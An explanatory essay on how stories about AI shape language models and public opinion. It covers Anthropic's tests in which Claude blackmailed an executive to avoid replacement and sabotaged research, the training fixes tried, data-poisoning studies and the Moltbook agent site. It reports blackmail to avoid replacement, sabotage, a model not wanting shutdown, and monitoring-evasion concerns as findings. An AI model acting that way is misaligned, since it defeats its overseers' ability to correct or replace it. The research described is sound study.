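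Changing the AI's name provided another clue. When a test gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often even as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model playing someone else drifts away from the character that safety training has shaped. They think it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. The best-known blackmail scenario also gave the model a different name, Alex.

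If models learn behaviour from stories about AI, different stories should change that behaviour. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of new fiction in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was deliberately about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had not been trained on the stories. With a larger collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. That collection also included factual-looking documents about the constitution, so the drop cannot be attributed to the stories alone.

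These experiments show that stories can help fix the problem, but they don't show that stories caused it. Fiction about admirable AI could replace a bad expectation wherever it came from. Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it still blackmails people, and Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

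Other remedies did not use fiction. Training Claude on examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1 per cent. This suggests that Claude had lacked practice in reasoning about such choices, whatever stories about AI it had read.

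Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. One of their collections contained out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. It worked much less well than documents that simply described good behaviour. They point out that most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters, and that their small models may have been unable to apply what they learned from a gentle story to a high-stakes test. Many of Anthropic's stories narrated the character's reasons and feelings in detail, which may explain the difference in results, but the models and tests differed as well.

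### How the explanation became a headline

Anthropic published three versions of its explanation, and the explanation changed between them. According to the technical post, safety training left a gap that science fiction probably filled. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, traces the behaviour to the pretrained model without naming science fiction as the cause. On X, the company wrote that the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

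Most headlines mentioned the evil stories but left out the gap. In the first sentence of *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner narrows "internet text" to fictional stories. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is equally firm, but the article keeps the words "most likely".

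The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) listed Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL among the causes. These examples make the cause easier to picture, but Anthropic had named neither. The article also wrongly reported that the AI characters in the new training stories faced the same kind of trap as Claude. The stories were about something else, which made the result much more surprising. Further down, the article restored several qualifiers, including that the explanation may be incomplete.

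IFLScience reported the effect of renaming the AI, which most others left out, but moved it from the sabotage test to the blackmail test and described the renamed model as only "a bit more likely" to misbehave. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes quoted the company's sentence about post-training and accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own poor training. The accusation is a little unfair, since the technical post says openly that Anthropic's safety training was inadequate. But her readers learn that post-training played a part, which most of the headlines left out.

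Elon Musk also added a human villain to the explanation. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Maybe me too'*, reports that Musk responded to Anthropic's findings by asking, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then accepted some of the blame himself. None of Anthropic's experiments separated the effects of Yudkowsky's warnings, film scripts and the rest of the web. Rogelberg's headline says that Claude learned to blackmail "users", again replacing the fictional executive with real customers.

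### Human characters count too

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) suggests that models may learn how to behave just as well from stories about people as from stories about AI. Everyone in this argument had assumed that they learn from stories about AI. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help turns rude, and the adviser responds with friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice.

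The researchers then had another AI play a user who asked the retrained model for help with everyday problems. When the user insulted it, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations, compared with under 1 per cent for a model trained only on harmless stories. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite. The stories made up 1.7 per cent of the training set, and none of them contained an AI.

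Models also copied some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. After training on both, the assistant brought up bees in about half of the test conversations and crows in about a tenth. The researchers swapped the animals in a second run, in case bees were easier to learn. When they instructed the model to be dismissive, the preference reversed. They call a model's tendency to take on more from characters who resemble the role it is playing the affinity effect.

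If the effect holds in full-scale training, stories about HAL should influence an assistant more than stories about the Terminator, because HAL is polite, knowledgeable and helpful until he turns on the crew. A story about a human doctor who quietly poisons rude patients might have as much influence as one about HAL. In preliminary experiments, stories with AI characters did not clearly influence the assistant more than stories with human ones. The study also cites earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who identified the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of them was about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

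These findings weaken the claim that fiction about evil AI is the main source of the problem, but they support the broader idea that models learn how to behave from characters. It is uncertain whether the results apply to real training, because the researchers used concentrated doses of short, repetitive stories after pretraining. The effect was substantially weaker in one experiment that mixed the stories with text more like real training data.

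A model can talk like a fictional villain even after further training that contains no characters. Jan Betley and his colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and one of the models then declared that AI should rule the world (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The model had presumably learned such lines in pretraining, and training on the code brought them out. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples to pretraining did not prevent this kind of spillover.

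### Sydney, a character who came back

Usually nobody can say which text a model learned a particular character from, but Sydney is an exception. In early 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, made startling personal declarations to users and unsettled a New York Times columnist in one conversation. Within weeks Microsoft changed the system so that Sydney no longer appeared. By then people had posted its conversations across the web, along with commentary, jokes and imitations, and later models were trained on this material.

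Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, collected variants of the Sydney character. They asked 12 models to write fairy tales about pairs of animals, many of them with a hidden meaning about humans and AI. Each model wrote as itself, as "Classic Sydney" (given Microsoft's leaked original instructions), and as "Memetic Sydney" (given only the instruction "You are Sydney"). This produced 4,536 texts, including a few refusals.

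Memetic Sydney resembles a figure from folklore because the model has to assemble the character from what other people recorded and added. Some of the original's habits survived. The first Sydney tended to repeat nearly identical phrases, probably because of a technical fault in how Bing generated text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no such fault, but as Sydney it wrote a turtle and a hedgehog who confess their weaknesses to each other in long runs of very similar sentences. This is a single hand-picked example, and the researchers leave a proper comparison of styles to others.

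The collection shows that models can play Sydney when asked. It does not show that Sydney affects them otherwise. Some models resisted even when asked. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the time when given Microsoft's original instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the fable but prefaced it with a statement that it was Claude.

### Moltbook, where people played the machines

In late January 2026, a site called Moltbook seemed to show what AI agents would say if left to themselves. It worked like Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and to be discussing the end of the age of humans.

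Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". In AI circles, "takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI's abilities, and "adjacent" meant that Moltbook only resembled one. NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* dropped that qualification, shortening the phrase to "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff". BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* has "sci-fi takeover", which implies that machines are seizing power.

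Much of the drama on Moltbook came from people. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that many of the viral comments were by people posing as bots. People also set up the real bots' accounts and told them how to behave. BGR mentions a security hole that let people post as any agent. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that Harlan Stewart investigated some of the viral posts and concluded that people had apparently written or directed them. Stewart works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which warns that AI could destroy humanity, so he had no obvious motive for playing the posts down.

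People who posed as plotting machines were engaging in what folklorists call pseudo-ostension, like the prankster in the haunted house. Some readers took their posts for a real awakening, and that mistake was quasi-ostension.

The debunking then went too far as well. An AI-written summary on NDTV's page claims that the site "had mostly human posts", which nobody had established. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly told The Verge that the human share was "close to impossible to measure". *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from February 2026, starts from the same problem. Unless researchers separate human influence from the agents' own output, they cannot tell whether a discussion of machine consciousness came from the agents or from owners who had noticed that such posts attract attention.

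Most of what appeared on Moltbook was duller than the screenshots of it. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from the site's first weeks. About 21 per cent of the substantive posts were about the agents themselves, and 63 per cent were about outside subjects such as technology and finance. The most active 1 per cent of agents produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments. Among the texts a classifier labelled emotional, fear was the most common emotion, at 43 per cent.

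Dube and colleagues also examined the software that most of the agents ran on. Each time an agent writes, the software assembles a file describing the agent's identity, along with its instructions, some stored notes and the posts it is replying to. This material largely determines what the agent writes. The researchers attribute the agents' apparent existential distress to the models having learned to write from humans, who have no other vocabulary for describing their condition. This interpretation is reasonable, but their data cannot confirm it.

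A legend needs people who remember it and pass it on. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to one another and built up no shared memory. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and colleagues, 2026) found that attention on the site followed some of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, with a few posts getting most of it. But a crowd can produce those patterns without anyone remembering a story. So far, the agents seem to be drawing separately on similar training text rather than forming a community with its own folklore.

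### Can a model perform a legend?

When a model blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced, it seems to act out the story of HAL. The model need not believe the story for this to count as ostension. Human performers often don't believe the legends they act out. Ronald O'Bryan poisoned his son's Halloween sweets hoping that other people believed the legend of an anonymous maniac who poisons children's sweets.

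Ostension requires a deliberate act, and it is uncertain whether a model's behavior counts as one. In the blackmail tests, some models wrote out their reasons first, noted that blackmail was ethically questionable, and went ahead. In a person, that would show the act was deliberate. With a model, it is unclear whose reasoning it would be. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values, then asked them open-ended questions in two forms, about what "Claude" thinks and about what "you" think. The answers differed, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

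The story must also explain the form of the act. The blackmail tests probably don't meet this condition, because the researchers supplied the affair, the deadline and the e-mail account, and a model that knew nothing about HAL could still work out that a threat might succeed. The assistant that talks about bees clearly meets it, because only the stories could explain the bees. Researchers can check a story's influence on a model by training another copy without the story and comparing how the two behave, whereas investigators of human cases have to guess what someone would have done without hearing the legend.

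The concept of ostension also depends on a difference between telling a story and acting it out, which language models blur. A model writes a short story about a blackmailing computer and an actual blackmail message in the same way, by continuing a text. The message becomes an act when someone connects the model to an e-mail account. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude read the test as the opening of a drama, it may have been continuing the story while the software around it turned its words into actions.

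In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it called it a test. This may suggest that the model was not acting out a story, but a character in a thriller also believes the events are real, and a model that says it is being tested is no longer playing the character. Since the evidence fits both readings, it is safer to reserve "ostension" for people, including those who posed as bots on Moltbook, and to say that a model reproduces a pattern from its training text only when an experiment shows that it does.

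### Whether to write less about AI danger

If frightening text makes models worse, people who warn about AI could be adding to the danger. The best evidence that it does comes from the model trained on bad examples at the end of pretraining, which was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. The 100 stories about vengeful advisers are also worrying, because they show how little text it can take to teach a model a bad habit.

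In both cases, though, the researchers chose the text, concentrated it and decided when to train the model on it, and an essayist controls none of this. When Tice and colleagues spread bad examples throughout training, they needed more than seven million documents to raise the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on one set of questions, and post-training more than reversed the rise. So one more warning on the web is very unlikely to make a measurable difference.

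Developers are in a much better position to deal with the problem, because they can filter the text, reorder it or add to it. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing discussion of AI. Models made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time with the added examples, compared with 31 per cent when the discussion was removed. Many of these examples show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so somebody has to describe the harmful action first. If nobody discussed AI danger online, developers would have less of this material, and people would be less able to judge what the companies are doing. Asking people to keep quiet may not work anyway, as LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk showed.

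The case for care is stronger with a few kinds of text. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. Developers can do this without anyone removing the pages from the web. Novelists who want to help could write more AI characters who are tempted but behave well. Some people already produce such stories for models to read, and Tice and colleagues thank a group called Hyperstition for several hundred thousand of them.

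## What the stories do to public understanding

Researchers can't raise a second copy of a person without the stories, as they can train a second copy of a language model, and most adults knew about the Terminator long before anyone surveyed them about AI. Evidence about the public comes from polls, interviews and short experiments, which are useful for different questions. Polls can measure what people believe, for example that AI will probably escape human control, and how much they worry. The two can differ, since someone may think extinction quite likely and still worry more about their job. Neither measurement shows whether a story caused the belief or the worry. To find that out, researchers have to show the story to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare their answers.

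### What people believe and what worries them

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could end humanity. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll on the question that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. Other pollsters asked in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from that month, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026.

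| Poll | Question | Belief or worry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | Will AI destroy humanity? | Belief | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | Will AI become too advanced for humans to control? | Belief | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Belief | 63% at least moderate |
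| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Worry | 73% very or somewhat |
| YouGov, 2026 | Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? | Worry | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because a "moderate risk" is a much weaker claim than "somewhat likely", and people can be concerned about something they think improbable. Headline writers ignored these differences. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), for example, presented answers to Politico's question about the size of a risk as a finding about fear.

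When pollsters ask people to choose between dangers, people usually worry less about extinction by a runaway machine than about other harms. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing it by themselves. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that the most common fear was losing jobs to AI (64 per cent), followed by cognitive dependency, or relying on AI so much that people think less for themselves (56 per cent). In CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans' worries also included jobs, and they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

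The YouGov comparison is the only one here that repeats a question over several years. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 among conservatives. That difference is hard to explain if a frightening story simply scares whoever hears it. The poll can't show why the groups differed. They may have heard different stories or trusted different tellers, or AI may have become a party-political subject for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

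*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the common suspicion that films have given the public an inflated idea of what AI can do. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 members of Anthropic's staff. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of American workers expected that of their own jobs.

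The public expects much less of AI than the people who build it do, which suggests that films have not inflated public expectations. These staff may be wrong, since they chose to work at an AI company and stand to gain if its products succeed. Films could also distort people's ideas about an AI's goals without affecting how capable they think it is. Sacher and colleagues suggest that experience with AI explains the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of other Americans reported that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less.

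### Do extinction stories distract people?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics also argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to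 rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

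| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
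| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did make AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did, in the second study, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the plausible range for the true effect is about

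0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least after reading five headlines. People in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Even a careful study of stories can be levelled and sharpened when its own author retells it. Hoes and Gilardi write in their article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but their title is firmer. Hoes went further on social media, writing that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", in a post quoted in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*.

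The experiment has more important limits. Participants read a few headlines once, but people encounter the real stories repeatedly over many years. A headline also has no characters and hardly any plot. Above all, ratings by individuals can't show how governments, newspapers and research funders divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but likewise considers the effect on institutions an open question.

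The institutional version of the argument depends on several claims, including that extinction talk increases hype and investment in AI, and that the extra hype draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the extinction talk too. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction, but they could do that whether or not anyone was discussing extinction.

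Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction stories don't move people enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate stories about human extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. They work in advocacy and were looking for messages that mobilise people, so their result is mainly about persuasion, and a message about jobs may persuade more people without improving their understanding of extinction.

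None of these experiments used a film. The nearest comparison I would trust comes from another subject, climate change.

 

Thomas Lowe and colleagues studied British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which sudden climate change freezes the northern hemisphere. After seeing it, viewers were more worried about climate change but thought such extreme events less likely, and they had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction. A film about AI could likewise make people more worried while making catastrophe seem less likely, and a poll that measured only concern would not detect the second effect.

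### Do people picture a conscious robot?

A misaligned AI system can be dangerous without a body, feelings or a grudge. Critics of AI stories often claim that the public instead imagines a robot that becomes conscious and hates its makers.

Fiction has long supplied that image. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how cultures imagine intelligent machines, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will bring longer lives, freedom from work, the satisfaction of their desires, and power over others. The corresponding fears are losing their humanity, becoming obsolete, growing apart from one another, and facing an uprising. Robot rebellion is therefore only one of the four fears. Another, obsolescence, matches the fear of losing jobs, which tops Anthropic's survey. People didn't necessarily get that fear from books,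 since workers feared being replaced by machines long before AI existed.

In a British survey published in 2019, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan found that 42 per cent of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. They also presented respondents with eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. Only two, one about easier lives and one about longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many people who once thought of AI as a robot have since spent hours typing to a program that has no body.

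Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that Hollywood and science fiction keep people from understanding what the technology can currently do. One remarked that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence are very easy to talk about but aren't necessarily the greatest risk. These are informed opinions about the public, but the interviewers did not measure what the public thought.

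Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such images in a much larger body of text. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, all from 2018 onwards and mentioning AI or a closely related term. Software then grouped words used in similar ways into topics. One Twitter topic included "terminator", "robocop" and "film", and another included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". Other topics covered cancer, vacuum cleaners, chips and bias, so catastrophe was one subject among many.

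Anthis and colleagues also carried out 57 interviews with people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, speaking to 13 people in both years. Even these professionals brought up films. One participant, Charles, hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, where the captain gives the computer orders, rather than *WALL-E*, where people have become slaves to technology. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought that AI systems probably had no subjective experience or overarching goal, so nobody could imagine things from their point of view. Anthis and colleagues conclude that the picture of AI as a humanlike, science-fiction technology is among the hardest to change. But they say their method can't support strong claims about causes, and professionals who attend AI events are a poor guide to what everyone else imagines.

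Polls only partly support the theory that killer robots dominate Americans' thinking about AI. More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting alone. In an interview with Wiblin in September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a public afraid that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. That fear is fairly close to what safety researchers fear, and a person can have it without imagining a conscious machine.

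There is decent evidence that many people have associated AI with robots and films, but little that the association makes them misunderstand the risk. The review of anthropomorphism similarly concludes that humanlike descriptions may make speculative dangers more vivid, but that researchers still need to test their causal role. For example, someone who expects a dangerous AI to be angry might overlook one that politely falsifies its results. Researchers could test for such effects directly by showing some people a robot film and others an explanation of misalignment, then asking both groups which of several AI systems looked dangerous and why.

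### When an exaggeration is exposed

The other claimed harm is that exaggerated stories discredit accurate ones. Someone who learns that the Air Force drone never killed its operator, even in simulation, may dismiss the blackmail tests, which did happen. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it for AI.

The closest example in the interviews is a participant called Sergio, who told Anthis that he would "switch off completely" on hearing "catastrophic" or other big words. He was objecting to alarming language in general, not to a story he had seen debunked. Opponents of regulation can use a warning's resemblance to fiction against it, even if the warning is true and no story has been debunked. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos and finds that Marc Andreessen's associates his critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator.

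Research on other dangers gives the idea some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking cover. But a tornado warning comes from one official source and turns out to be right or wrong within the hour, while warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another. Even if an anecdote about a drone is false, other warnings about AI could still be right.

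Public opinion since 2023 shows no obvious sign that exaggerated stories have made warnings about AI less credible. Fact-checkers corrected the drone story that June, and concern about AI ending humanity has since risen among liberals and stayed level among conservatives. This is weak evidence, because concern might have risen further without the exaggerations. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. At least 47 per cent (74 + 73 − 100) must therefore have given both answers, which suggests that distrust of some of the most prominent people who warn about AI doesn't stop people from worrying about it.

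Studies of correction are more helpful on what to do after an error. In a classic experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the cylinders to explain the fire. They did this less often when the correction gave another cause, such as arson. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that strengthened the false belief.

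If these results carry over, correcting an AI story is worthwhile, but people will still believe part of it after a bare denial. "The Air Force never ran this test" doesn't explain where the story came from. A better correction adds that an officer had described a thought experiment as if it were a test. Neither study measured whether a correction made people doubt other, accurate warnings from the same source, so neither tests the claim about lost credibility.

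Apart from any effect of exposure, warnings about AI risk attracting people to build it. Anthis and colleagues point out that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can easily lose its second half, leaving what sounds like investment advice. They cite Sam Altman, who credited Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but it is a documented case of a warning helping to have this effect.

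### Stories in official documents

Claims about extinction have reached governments. In May 2023 leading scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The statement doesn't describe how AI would cause extinction, so she could cite it as a reason to act without endorsing any particular story of the disaster.

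Officials have also used the distraction argument. A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee listed cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks, but added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. These documents show officials using both stories, but not whether the stories changed their decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev are similarly cautious, and say the manifestos they studied have the "potential" to shape policy by narrowing the options that governments consider.

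## How the stories draw people into AI safety research, and put others off

A few people change their careers after hearing warnings about AI. Many prominent AI safety researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing helped bring them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and others credit a book, a podcast or a friend. Some machine-learning researchers encountered the same ideas and decided to stay away from the field.

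### Essays, a wizard and a book about superintelligence

The oldest route into the field is LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essays teach a way of reasoning and argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Between 2010 and 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. The novel isn't about AI, but readers who enjoy Harry's way of thinking go looking for more of it and find LessWrong and its arguments about AI.

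One newcomer who introduced themselves in *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025) had discovered the site through the novel, had recently lost their religious faith, and was starting a student group for PauseAI. They wrote that "taking death seriously" had made them rethink how they spent their time. The novel may have encouraged that thought, since Yudkowsky's Harry regards death as an enemy to defeat, but losing the hope of an afterlife could have done so too.

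Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws people in more directly, by arguing at length that advanced AI is dangerous. The blog Wait But Why retold the ideas of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil for a much wider audience. 80,000 Hours has run a podcast of long interviews since 2017, and listeners convinced by a guest can get career advice from the same organisation.

Explanatory videos are another way into the field, though one early test was disappointing. In 2023, MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, advertised on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. While applications were still open, the organisers had not yet seen a massive influx from these channels. Some viewers may have applied years later by another route.

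The stories now include two works from 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario that assigns dates to its events. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The most detailed surveys of how people enter AI safety research date from 2020 and 2023, so they can't measure the effect of either work.

The stories recruit people to build AI as well, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* counts Sam Altman among them.

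### What people in the field remember

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who did, or were considering, work meant to benefit the long-term future, including work to reduce the risks of AI. It asked for their "origin story" and how they first came across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or related ideas such as Bostrom's on existential risk. Their median age when they first did so was 20, and 27 per cent had been 18 or younger. Someone they knew played a part in 79 of 217 cases (36 per cent).

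The analyst had trouble deciding whether to credit a story or the friend who recommended it. If a friend casually recommended Yudkowsky's novel and the respondent loved it and ended up on LessWrong, the analyst credited the novel. Counting personal contact only when the friend was central lowered its share by about ten percentage points. The analyst conceded that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

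The 2023 survey asked 329 people to name, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most influenced their careers. They included employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, published the results in a post written from a personal perspective. Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that ran the survey, which funds training and recruitment. These are some of the most common answers:

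| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

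The six writers received 101 mentions in total, more than the university groups, although some people probably named two or three of them. Singer and MacAskill are philosophers known mainly for arguing that people should do far more to help others. Some of their readers were presumably interested in the moral argument first and heard about AI later.

The figure for 80,000 Hours covers all the organisation's work, not just its podcast. In the 2020 survey, only about 2 per cent of respondents had been introduced to the ideas by any podcast, compared with about 7 per cent in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. The funder's sample contained few recent recruits, and podcasts had only recently become a common way to discover the ideas.

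Asya suspects that books and events affect people differently. People may read about AI risk online for years in a detached way, then attend a workshop with others at the same stage and start to consider changing careers. This is a guess based on anecdotes, and Asya funds such workshops, but it fits many of the individual accounts.

### What the surveys cannot measure

These answers depend on memory. The median respondent in 2020 had first encountered the ideas in about 2015 and had since spent five years talking with people who had read the same books. When the survey asked about influences of any kind, people listed 867, and Open Philanthropy could match only about 38 per cent of them to a particular person, organisation, work or meeting place. The rest included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament, which are less interesting as origin stories but may matter more.

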